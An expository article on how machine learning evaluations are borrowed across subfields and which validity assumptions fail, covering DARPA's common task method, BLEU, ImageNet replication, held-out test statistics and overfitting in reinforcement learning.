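# How evaluation methods move between machine learning subfields, and which assumptions fail

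## What an evaluation assumes, and what it means to borrow one

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its researchers work in subfields, such as computer vision, language processing and robot learning, each with its own tasks, data and standards of evidence. An evaluation is a test of what a trained system can do or tends to do. Researchers often take tests from other subfields or from outside machine learning. A borrowed evaluation is a test designed for one kind of system or task that others then use on a different kind.

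The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a simple example of a borrowed evaluation. Strong US secondary-school students sit it without calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Developers now use the same problems as a benchmark to compare language models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that a score on these problems alone would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which were difficult for models of that time. A teacher who sees a high mark can reasonably assume that the student could also multiply two long numbers, given time. Nobody had shown that this held for the models, so it was unsafe to draw that conclusion from their scores, even though the questions and marking had not changed.

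### An argument from a score to a claim

The exam itself has no fault in this story. The trouble lies in the step from the mark to the conclusion, and that step is easier to inspect when someone writes it out. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give it the form

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for a list of assumptions, and I for the inference that someone wants to draw. The scores do not yield I without A. Each item in A is a premise: a condition that must hold for the score to support the claim.

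The idea comes from psychological and educational testing. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." In the paper's example, a system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is fair evidence that it can also solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook, since the two draw on similar techniques. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons like a human expert, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems barely test.

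Some measurement theorists disagree and hold that validity is a property of the test itself. In their view, a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure causes the scores. The argument-based view is easier to work with when a test moves between kinds of system, because the wording of the test can stay the same while its scores no longer support the same conclusion. A defender of the causal view could reply that the attribute causes the scores in students but not in models, which in practice calls for much the same checks.

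Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt a four-step procedure: state the intended inference, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. They apply it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was for years the main measure of progress in computer vision. Models that do well on ImageNet are considerably less accurate on other sets of images, but their ranking stays largely the same. A model's ImageNet error rate is therefore a poor estimate of its error rate on images in general, but a better ImageNet rank is decent evidence of a better image classifier.

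### Premises that most evaluations share

Evaluators have to decide what counts as one test case before they can compute a score. People usually judge a human translator's work as a complete text, but machine translation contests have compared single sentences, and so missed errors that show only in context. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to question claims that machines match human translators. The choice is harder with an agent, a language model that takes a series of actions through tools such as a web browser and sees the result of each. One case might be a single action or the entire attempt, and judging each action separately can miss a harmful result that the agent reaches through twenty harmless-looking steps.

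The cases are also a sample from a larger set, and the score generalizes to that set only if the sampling was sound. In a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items, while 12.3% relied entirely on datasets already at hand. Even careful designers choose samples to suit their own purposes. The curators of the ImageNet contest included 120 dog breeds among its 1,000 categories to make the task harder, so a model's score depends rather heavily on how well it distinguishes breeds.

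A third premise is that the dataset's labels supply the right answers. ImageNet gives every picture one label, although by one estimate about a fifth of the pictures could plausibly carry several. To compensate, the contest let a model make five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka observe that, for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full credit, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, a mailbox, a street sign and an Irish terrier gets none.

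Every test also assumes that some changes make no difference. Examiners rarely ask students the same question in five different wordings, because they expect the same answer each time. Language models can react to small changes in wording, so evaluators need to check this assumption when testing them. The check matters most for matched pairs, which are pairs of test cases that differ only in the property being tested, such as two loan applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex. If the two cases also differ in another way that affects the model, the comparison no longer isolates that property.

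The last premise connects the score to whatever people care about. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, break it into six assumptions that together would turn "this model is accurate" into "this model is fit for use":

- only the consequences of using the model matter, and not, for example, how its makers obtained the data;
- the setting reduces to the model's inputs and the correct outputs;
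- once the model has made its prediction, the evaluator can ignore the input;
- benefits and harms fit on one numerical scale, within a person and across people;
- all errors are equally bad;
- the test data resemble the data the model will meet in use.

The fifth assumption clearly fails when a model labels a photograph of a person as an animal, because plain accuracy gives this error the same weight as confusing two kinds of chair. Hutchinson and colleagues also examined 200 papers from vision and language conferences. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, and only 31 reported whether differences were statistically significant. Such tests suit a researcher comparing learning algorithms. A hospital that relies on the published score to decide whether to install the model is borrowing the evaluation to answer a different question,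 even if the model and the type of data are the same.

### Internal, external and construct validity

These premises can fail in a few ways. One is a failure of internal validity, which means that the test score is not a good estimate of the score the model would get on fresh cases from the same source. Internal validity requires test data that are independent of the model, properly sampled, and numerous enough. CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, did not meet the independence requirement. About 10% of its test images had duplicates in the training set, and when researchers removed the duplicates, performance fell by as much as 14% in relative terms.

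A result has external validity if it carries over to other data, settings or measures. Pretraining on ImageNet helps a model that will later read chest X-rays, but Liao and colleagues cite a study in which models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to read the X-rays better. A hospital therefore could not use the ImageNet ranking to choose a model.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Some classifiers that seemed to recognise a collapsed lung on an X-ray had learned to find a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, because most of the positive training images showed one. Their performance dropped by more than 20% on images without drains, which are the clinically relevant cases because untreated patients most need a detector.

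Writers classify validity differently. Freiesleben and Zezulka use "construct validity" to cover all kinds of validity, while *Measurement to Meaning* distinguishes five. One of the five, criterion validity, asks whether a test agrees with an established standard. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves it out when judging safety tests of agents, because no established standard exists for the properties those tests target. This makes borrowed tests harder to check, since the easiest way to check one is to compare it with a trusted test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also warns that construct validity in one condition does not guarantee equivalent measurement in another, which must be tested separately (as "measurement invariance").

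Liao and colleagues made the broadest attempt to sort evaluation failures across machine learning. They reviewed 107 critical surveys from computer vision, language processing, recommender systems, reinforcement learning and other subfields, nearly all of which compare methods on benchmarks, a habit that goes back to shared tests which DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored in the 1980s. Their taxonomy separates a task, which is an abstract aim such as "classify images", from a learning problem, which is one particular dataset with one particular metric. Internal failures arise within a single learning problem:

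- different implementations of the same method (the best of three versions of one reinforcement-learning algorithm earned a reward of nearly 2,000 on a simulated running task, and another version 500);
- errors in the test set, such as the CIFAR-100 duplicates;
- overfitting through repeated use of the same test set;
- comparison with weak or badly tuned rivals.

External failures occur when the metric, the data or the comparison with humans in a learning problem does not match the task the problem represents. The scheme has only two categories, and the chest drain example belongs in this one.

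The same failures turned up in one subfield after another, which suggests that lessons about them can also apply across subfields. But the scheme treats external validity as a relation between learning problems that represent the same task or similar ones, with less transfer expected as the problems become less alike. Some evaluations are borrowed between settings that have no task in common. A test of what a chatbot writes and a test of how a robot arm moves, for example, may share little beyond the word "safe". For such cases, it helps to look at how other sciences borrow methods.

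### Extending a method and reinterpreting it

Scientific disciplines often borrow models from one another, and Bradley and Thébault (2019) distinguish two ways of doing so in *Models on the Move*. In what they call imperialism, scientists extend a model to more phenomena of the same kind. For example, some economists explain the growth of cities by how firms weigh transport costs against competition, and they assume that these firms are the same sort of agent that economics already studies. If that assumption is right, the model's existing justification can extend to the new cases. In migration, scientists keep the model's mathematical structure but reinterpret what it represents.

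Their main example of migration starts with Boltzmann's 1872 model of a gas, which treats molecules as hard spheres that exchange energy when they collide. The model assumes that molecules always collide in pairs, which is an idealisation, or deliberate simplification. In a very dense gas, three or more molecules often collide at once, and in a very thin one there are hardly any collisions. The gases that physicists usually care about have densities in between, where most collisions are between pairs, so their density justifies the simplification.

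In 2000 the physicists Drăgulescu and Yakovenko adapted a model of gases to an economy, replacing molecules with people and energy with money. When two people meet, they pool all their money, and a random share goes to one and the rest to the other. After many meetings, the population settles into an exponential distribution of money, which resembles the bottom 80 to 90% of real wealth distributions. The model still assumes that exchanges happen in pairs. In a gas, that assumption is justified when the density is low enough to make three-way collisions rare, but people trading have no equivalent density, so the justification doesn't carry over.

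Bradley and Thébault conclude that a migrated model needs "re-sanctioning", meaning that its users must justify each idealisation again, with reasons from the new field. For the money model they suggest one possible reason, that a deal among many parties might break down into a series of two-party deals, but they do not claim that this works. They insist that losing the old justification does not make the idealisation illegitimate, and that critics should wait until someone has attempted a new one. A good fit with the data does not replace that attempt, and some economists dismissed the money model's fit as spurious.

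Bradley and Thébault draw their distinction between extension and reinterpretation for scientific models, and this reference applies it to evaluation methods. Doing so assumes that premises play the same role in a test as idealisations do in a model. Running an image classifier's test on photographs from another country is an extension, because each case is still a photograph and the right answer is still the name of an object. The main question is whether the new photographs are similar enough to the original ones. A test is reinterpreted when its parts stand for something else. For example, some methods examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. In a language model these numbers reflect text, but in a vision-language-action policy (VLA), a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, they also reflect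 a scene and a motion in progress. Even extensive evidence that such a method works on text does not establish whether it works on a VLA.

The parallel is imperfect in one respect. Bradley and Thébault classify a case as extension or reinterpretation by what the scientists believe they are doing, and they allow that this can be a matter of degree. With a test, the evaluators' beliefs determine which justification they must give, but not whether the premises hold, so a team that sincerely thinks it is only extending a test can be wrong.

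### The portability trap

Research on fairness in machine learning offers a related warning. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe a "portability trap", in which people fail to see that an algorithmic solution designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. They trace it to programmers' training, which teaches them to value code that works anywhere. Machine learning encourages reusing solutions this way because it groups problems by their form. Predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee are all classification problems, so the same tool seems to fit all three.

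The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator, or how people metered and paid for electricity. Similar problems have occurred with software. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) reports that practitioners found ready-made fairness toolkits hard to adapt to their own systems.

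Both accounts attribute failure to assumptions that suited the old setting and went unexamined in the new one. Selbst and colleagues add that a system may not transfer well even between two court jurisdictions, where the task and the kind of data are the same, so extending a method to a similar setting isn't necessarily safe. They think designing for portability almost always undoes the fairness that made the tool attractive, whereas Bradley and Thébault think a new justification can succeed. Bradley and Thébault's view seems right for a test of something like accuracy at naming objects. Selbst and colleagues' objection applies more strongly to a test of fairness or harm, because what counts as fair or harmful depends partly on the setting.

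*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that applying the same measurement procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. A team adapting a chatbot test for a robot might measure the same property even after rewriting the test from scratch, or might fail to measure it despite keeping every word.

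## How shared tests spread from speech recognition to other fields

Many of the tests that machine learning researchers borrow from one another combine public data, a fixed measure of success and an open competition for the best score. This format became standard in US speech recognition in the late 1980s, mainly because funders no longer trusted researchers' own accounts of their progress.

### The common task method

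John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, led the committee whose 1966 report brought deep cuts in US funding for machine translation. He then attacked speech recognition on similar grounds, complaining that attractive theories had replaced working systems. Funding later returned to artificial intelligence, but the overselling continued and the boom ended in a bust. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that each proposal promised more than the last, and that researchers declared the old problems solved at the end of every funding round. When Church began work on part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, people told him that all of syntax was already solved.

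Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, restarted funding for speech recognition in the mid-1980s by building his programme around evaluation. The US standards agency, now called NIST, prepared shared collections of recordings for all the teams. *Fairness and machine learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) counts one of these collections, TIMIT, among the oldest benchmark datasets. A prototype of TIMIT came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, with separate portions for training and testing.

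Researchers call this arrangement the common task method, or common task framework. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues describe it as public training data with the right answer attached to each example, competitors who each produce a rule for predicting those answers, and a referee who scores the rules on data the competitors have not seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka find many of the same principles already in Bill Highleyman's 1959 thesis on handwritten characters. Highleyman posted his dataset to other researchers, but DARPA had the money and authority to make the method the norm.

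Defense Department buyers and researchers both disliked shared tests at first. The buyers objected that no measurement would make an impossible task possible, and the researchers felt they were back in first grade, taking one test after another.

Speech recognition had a measure that suited the arrangement well. Word error rate (WER) compares a system's transcript with the words the speaker actually said. A program lines up the two texts and counts the words that the system replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) or added (insertions, I). If the correct transcript has N words, then

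WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a caller asks "Do you have trains after six?" and the transcript reads "Do you have drains after six?" That is one substitution in six words, a WER of about 17%. WER gives every word the same weight, and once someone has typed out the correct transcript, scoring needs no human judge.

### From speech to text and images

The format soon spread to other kinds of language research. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, accepted it readily because they had been sharing collections of documents and test queries since the 1960s. They scored a system by precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the system returns. DARPA and NIST expanded this shared testing with the Text Retrieval Conferences.

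The Message Understanding Conferences brought shared tests to information extraction, in which a system reads a news story and fills in a form about it. Their organisers followed the speech model of having a correct answer for every case, but took precision and recall from retrieval, where the terms had meant something rather different. Machine translation came next. In *The DARPA Methodology*, a workshop talk, White (1992) described the hope that machine translation would join DARPA's other speech and language programmes.

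In computer vision, the face recognition programme FERET adopted a similar format in 1993. According to Raji and colleagues, few face recognition algorithms before then had results on a common database, so nobody could compare them properly. Other sciences have since taken up the idea. A contest in predicting protein structures has run since 1994, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that far outperformed earlier methods in the contest. Meteorology, medicine, materials science and legal studies now have benchmarks too.

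### What the format assumes about a task

Karen Sparck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist and leading figure in retrieval, thought the common format hid large differences between these tasks, six of which she examined in *Automatic language and information processing* (2001). The format assumes that each task has a core part that an evaluator can score without asking who will use the output or why. It also assumes that the core has the same right answer for every use, and that a system with a better score on the core will be more useful in the larger job it serves.

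It is usually clear whether a transcript contains the words the speaker said. But apart from dictation, people seldom want the transcript itself. In spoken document retrieval, for example, a system transcribes recordings so that users can search them. The search index normally ignores word order and drops function words such as "the" and "of", so word error rate (WER) counts mistakes in words that the index doesn't use.

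Suppose a speaker says "the history of the trains in Spain". One system writes "a history of trains in Spain", which has two errors in seven words, a word error rate (WER) of 29%. Another writes "the history of the drains in Spain", with one error and a WER of 14%. The first transcript has the worse score but gives a perfect index, while anybody searching for trains would miss the recording if it were indexed from the second. Sparck Jones preferred a measure such as term error rate, which counts errors only in the words that matter for the index. She added that once transcripts are fairly good, the search method affects the results far more than the speech recogniser does.

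The link between score and usefulness is also weaker in a spoken timetable service, where the caller can supply what the system missed. In her example, the system fails to catch "after six" and asks the caller what exactly they want to know. The caller's next question includes both the time and the day, so the conversation takes no more turns than it would have with perfect transcription.

Translation has a much less definite core. Sparck Jones gives three acceptable Japanese versions of "She borrowed the book and failed to return it", which differ in structure and emphasis, and the English sentence doesn't determine which is best. The quality a translation needs also depends on its use. Someone skimming a list of Japanese papers can manage with rough English titles that lack articles, but a translated commercial contract has to keep its legal force.

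Sparck Jones thought that the organisers' answer key made extraction look misleadingly exact compared with translation. Suppose a report says that "Ruritanian Nativists kidnapped the Grandian ambassador, citing Grandian delinquencies", and the form has a space for the reason. The kidnappers may have chosen him because he was Grandian, because he was a conspicuous Grandian or because he formally represented his country. Whoever writes the answer key has to pick one, but the organisers had not said what the completed forms were for, so there was no basis for the choice.

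Summarising is even harder to evaluate. Her test passage reports that of a thousand wombats, half preferred shredded wheat and half rice crispies. Possible summaries include "Wombats have no cereal preferences", "Wombats will eat breakfast cereals" and "Huge test on wombats", and it is difficult to call any of them wrong without knowing the reader's purpose. Evaluators who only ask judges whether a summary is acceptable are assuming that its readers have the same interests and background as readers of the original.

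She also criticized her own field. Suppose a search for modern laser printing technology returns two relevant documents, at ranks 5 and 10, with similar paragraphs on the subject. The usual score gives full credit for both, although someone who has read the first learns little from the second.

Most of these examples are invented, so they show that the assumptions can fail, but not how often a better score has led to a worse product. Sparck Jones also credited the DARPA programmes with bringing speech researchers to an effective common technology, and she noted that DARPA had tested some summaries by whether they helped people with other work, such as judging which documents were relevant. She complained that researchers kept pursuing small gains on the core when, in retrieval at least, it was already fairly solid and they knew little about what users did with the results.

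### Human judges for machine translation

The organisers of DARPA's translation tests faced the lack of a single right answer almost ten years earlier. *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, by White, O'Connell and Carlson, describes tests from 1992 and early results from a cheaper method planned for 1993. The three DARPA systems translated from different languages and worked in very different ways. One of them, IBM's Candide, borrowed its statistical approach from speech recognition.

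To compare the systems, the organisers had professionals translate English newspaper articles about company mergers into French, Spanish and Japanese. The systems then translated these translations back into English. Twelve readers who did not know the source languages took a multiple-choice comprehension test, which measured how much a reader could learn from the output. Panels of three professional translators for each language also scored the systems' output for errors.

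The faster method used nine judges who needed only English. They rated adequacy by judging, fragment by fragment, how much of a human translation's content appeared in the machine's version. They also rated fluency, or how well formed each sentence was. On scales where 1 is perfect, Candide with human help scored 0.863 for adequacy and 0.853 for fluency, while a fully automatic Japanese system scored 0.250 and 0.214. Rating adequacy took 11 minutes per passage and rating fluency took 4, compared with 26 for the professional panel, and the new ratings separated the systems more clearly. But the samples were small, and nonprofessionals had produced the human translations used for comparison.

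White and colleagues also recorded how long people took to translate with the human-assisted systems. People using Candide needed about 69% of the time they would have needed alone. People using Pangloss, the Spanish system, were slower than those working alone, at about 150% of the time. These times are better evidence of whether a translator would want the system than the quality ratings are, and they are close to the kind of evidence Sparck Jones later asked for. She was less satisfied with the adequacy and fluency ratings, because a single scale still implies either that every use needs the top grade or that a lower grade is good enough for some unstated purpose.

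In 2002 an IBM team replaced most of this human work with BLEU, an automatic measure that counts the words and short phrases a machine translation shares with one or more human translations. Using several human translations helps because a sentence can be translated well in many ways. The team also compared BLEU scores with human ratings and found a strong correlation, which is the sort of new justification that Bradley and Thébault ask of a borrowed model. Church and Hestness recall a worry that a program tuned automatically to raise its BLEU score would find bad translations with high scores, but in practice the tuning worked remarkably well.

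Researchers then used such measures for other tasks, where that evidence did not apply. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers about evaluation in language processing and related fields, cites studies in which transferred metrics agreed poorly with human judgments. In conversation, for example, two good replies to "What shall we do tonight?" may have no words in common, whereas two good translations of a sentence usually share many.

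### Why researchers borrow tests

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how common this sort of reuse is for datasets. It covered 133 tasks, such as image generation and sentiment analysis, listed in Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers. In the median task, datasets made for other tasks accounted for 57.8% of dataset use, counted by papers. The median was 71.9% for vision tasks but 27.4% for language tasks, perhaps because language data are easier to collect or because language research communities are larger and more coherent.

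In the median task, 62.5% of the different datasets in use had been made for that task, but researchers used them less than the imported ones, so a shortage of new datasets does not explain the borrowing. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49% of papers evaluated on data developed for that task. Many used ImageNet, whose makers wanted to test whether programs could recognise and locate objects. An object recogniser has to match the label on an existing photograph, whereas an image generator makes a picture for which the dataset holds no right answer. Researchers who use the same photographs to evaluate generators therefore need to choose a new measure of success and justify it.

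Koch and colleagues caution that the catalogue is partly the work of volunteers, and that their analysis does not separate datasets that researchers adapted with new labels from those they reused unchanged. The figures show how widely data move between tasks, but they do not measure how often the resulting scores mislead.

Researchers reuse datasets from other fields partly because large ones take time and money to build. Only a few institutions have access to some kinds of data, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars. Datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset use in the catalogue. Using a familiar dataset also lets researchers compare a new method with years of earlier results.

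Researchers also reuse famous benchmarks for credibility. Reviewers recognise a good score on one, and Koch and colleagues argue that this social credit is hard to separate from scientific merit, even when a less famous dataset would suit the problem better. Funders respond to familiar measures too, and a chart of falling error rates helped DARPA's managers win support for their programme. All of these are sensible reasons to reuse a test, but they are not evidence that its scores support the new conclusion.

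### The case for borrowing

The format's defenders think researchers valued it for more than the money. The linguist Mark Liberman wrote in a 2011 conference abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science that DARPA's common tasks began as insurance against fraud and turned out to be an extraordinarily effective way for researchers to communicate. He thought the most important benefits might be lower barriers to entry and faster exchange of results. Teams that had objected to an official test twice a year began testing themselves every hour, and some groups joined the competitions without funding because taking part was so valuable.

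Church and Hestness report that before computational linguistics had shared tests, its reviewers favored papers from their own school of thought and marked down those from rival schools. In retrieval, which had shared tests, they found that a paper with good results did well whichever school it came from. Without an imperfect borrowed test, then, a field may have no test at all and settle arguments by reputation. A small field that cannot afford its own dataset has even more reason to accept the borrowed test.

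In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, accepts all the usual complaints about them, including narrow goals, gaming, bias and poor transfer to real use. Yet he writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Researchers often tried new designs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things like frogs and trucks, and then scaled up the promising ones for ImageNet. The designs that did better on one dataset mostly did better on the other.

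This is a strong case for borrowing a test to find better methods, but a weaker one for borrowing a test to predict how a system will perform for its users, and the defenders largely agree. Church and Hestness describe "Godfrey's gap", named after their colleague Jack Godfrey, who saw that systems did much better in academic competitions than on the tasks sponsors in government and industry cared about. Sparck Jones could have accepted most of what Liberman says about progress in speech recognition and still asked whether the transcripts helped anyone find a recording.

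Raji and colleagues think the trouble grows when the task becomes vague. The common task method began with fairly narrow jobs, such as transcribing speech, so evaluators could at least compare the test with the practical job. More recent benchmarks claim to measure "general" abilities. GLUE, for example, combines several language tests into one measure of language understanding, and there is no single practical job to check the total score against. Its creators reasoned that people who know a language can use it for any task, so a system that understands language should do well on many. Raji and colleagues accept that this approach could test a specific kind of generalization, but object that the chosen tasks reflect the available data more than any theory of understanding.

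Researchers may also be paying less attention to whether their measures suit the task. In the review by Dhar and colleagues, the share of papers addressing whether a better score brings practical benefits fell from 8.5% in 1981–2021 to 2.5% in 2022–2024. None of the 80 papers from those three years dealt with how metrics behave when they are moved between tasks. The review covers only a selection of papers and stops before much of the recent work on validity, so it cannot establish that the whole field lost interest. But the paper checklists of two major conference organisations, ACL and NeurIPS, also have no specific question about whether a metric made for one task suits another, although they cover data splits, statistical tests and reproducibility.

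## Held-out test sets and the assumption of independent, similar examples

In DARPA's shared tests, a referee scored each system on recordings that its makers had never seen. Most researchers have no referee, so they test their own models. They split their data into a training set, from which the model learns, and a held-out test set, which they keep aside to estimate how well the model will do on new cases. *Datasets*, a chapter of *Fairness and machine learning*, traces the spread of this practice partly to an archive of small datasets that David Aha, a doctoral student in California, put online in 1987.

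The estimate depends on three premises. The test cases must be independent, so that each adds new information. They must come from the distribution of interest, meaning the cases the final claim covers, in the right proportions. And the model must not have been trained on the test cases or chosen using its scores on them.

### How precise a test score can be

Suppose that all three premises hold and that a model gets 12% of its n test cases wrong. Its true error rate, over an endless supply of such cases, is probably near 12%. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. For one model, the chance that the two rates differ by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). For k models, the chance that at least one estimate is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting that equal to a tolerable risk δ and solving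 for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With δ at 0.05 and 10,000 test cases, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points for one model and 2.3 for a thousand. Even a million models would only raise it to 3.0, because the margin depends on k only through its logarithm. A small test set widens the margin far more. With 20 cases, the margin for a single model is about 30 points, so a system that succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts could have a true success rate as low as 50%. Attempts with a physical robot are slow, so a robotics team may have only 20. Hoeffding's bound has to cover every possible error rate, so the real uncertainty is often somewhat smaller.

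The best score among several models tends to be too high. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech give an example with two equally good models. If each is as likely to score above its true level as below it, the higher score is too high 75% of the time. The bound allows for this because it covers all k models at once, but only if researchers fixed those models before seeing any test scores. It does not cover models designed in response to earlier scores. For example, on a test with two possible answers, someone could submit hundreds of sets of random guesses, keep the ones that scored slightly above half, and combine them by majority vote. The combination would score well above half on that test set but no better than chance on new cases.

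Textbooks have warned against reusing test sets since at least 1973, when one called it "training on the testing data". Another advises researchers to keep the test set in a vault until the analysis is over. In practice, researchers publish test sets online and may evaluate models on a popular one tens of thousands of times.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 pictures for almost ten years. To find out how much damage this had done, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed each object. They then tested models from a decade of research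 on 10,000 new ImageNet pictures and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures.

Every model did worse, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. On the more lenient score that allows five guesses, the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

To find the cause, they divided the change in error into three parts. If L is a model's error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the distributions behind them, then

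L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The last part is chance variation in the new sample, about one point either way with 10,000 pictures. The first part measures how far researchers had adapted their models to the old test set. Later models had more opportunity for this, so if adaptation were the main cause, their gains over earlier models should have been smaller on the new pictures than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. The middle part, a difference between the two distributions, was therefore the most likely cause, although Recht and colleagues could not exclude a form of adaptation that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

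They also showed how small a difference in distribution could be enough. For each picture they recorded the share of workers who had selected it as an example of its class. Then they made three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels:

| Average share of workers who selected each picture | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
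| 93% | +2.1 points |

The main results come from the first set, which was closest to the original. Changing how strongly the workers had to agree moved scores by about 14 points, yet someone documenting the procedure might have left that detail out. An accuracy of 83% on ImageNet therefore describes performance on one particular collection of pictures and does not hold even for a careful copy.

The order of the models hardly changed, however. The leader fell to third and the fourth-placed model moved up to first, but most models stayed within a place or two of where they had been. Recht and colleagues give a simple mathematical picture of how this could happen. Each model j has a skill s_j, each image has a difficulty τ, and the model labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s_j − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If difficulties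 in a test set have a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

Φ( (s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Harder pictures raise μ and lower every model's accuracy, but a more skilful model still scores higher. They offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It shows that a stable ranking requires roughly the same pictures to be hard for all the models. Two models with different weaknesses could swap ranks when the pictures change.

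Later work has mostly found stable rankings. *Datasets* cites a 2021 study in which models kept much the same order across many datasets and a wide range of changes to the data. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures whose makers tried to match ImageNet only in size. They retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main contribution of benchmarks to science. There are exceptions. Better ImageNet models had no clear advantage on the chest X-rays, and in the 1990s neural networks did no better than a rival method on benchmarks of handwritten digits. That result was one reason many researchers lost interest in neural networks, whose advantage became clear only on newer tests such as ImageNet.

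Repeated testing also did less harm than textbooks had predicted. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly checked their progress against one held-out set and a second, unused set decided the winner. It compared the rankings on the two sets and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One possible reason is that researchers tend to publish, and build on, only clear improvements over the previous record. Avrim Blum and Hardt used the same idea in an algorithm called the Ladder, which reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by some margin, and they proved that the reported scores stay accurate. Another possible reason is that researchers try fairly similar models, which leaves them few ways to exploit the test set by accident.

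### Game players tested on their training levels

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from the rewards it collects in an environment, such as a video game. Researchers long evaluated programs on the same games and levels used for training, because they defined the problem as collecting as much reward as possible over time, with no separate testing stage.

A program called Brute exposed this problem by searching for a sequence of button presses that scored well and then replaying it without looking at the screen. At one time it beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Researchers responded by adding randomness to the test, which Brute could not handle. Some started each game from a different position, and others used "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes repeats the player's previous move instead of making the new one.

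Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) asked in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* whether the same precautions would expose a neural network that had memorised its training levels. They used mazes in which a player could earn at most 2.1 points, and kept a separate set for testing. Players that trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of the simplest mazes all reached 2.1 on those mazes. On new mazes, players with a standard design for images averaged −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1 points respectively.

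In another version, the researchers randomly chose whether each object in each training maze would earn or lose points, so there was no general rule to learn. Players still averaged 2.0 points on 1,000 such mazes, which they could only do by memorising them, and scored about −0.1 on new ones.

Random starts and sticky actions barely revealed this memorisation. Players that failed on new mazes kept high scores on their old ones, because a neural network can usually recover from one wrong move and continue along a route it has memorised. Researchers had borrowed a check that worked on Brute, but it assumed that a memorising player cannot handle small disturbances, which was false for these networks. Zhang and colleagues recommended separate training and test levels instead, as in the rest of machine learning.

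*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) studied how many training levels an agent needs before it copes with new ones. It used CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply is practically unlimited. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) repeated the experiment with a larger collection of games and found that closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

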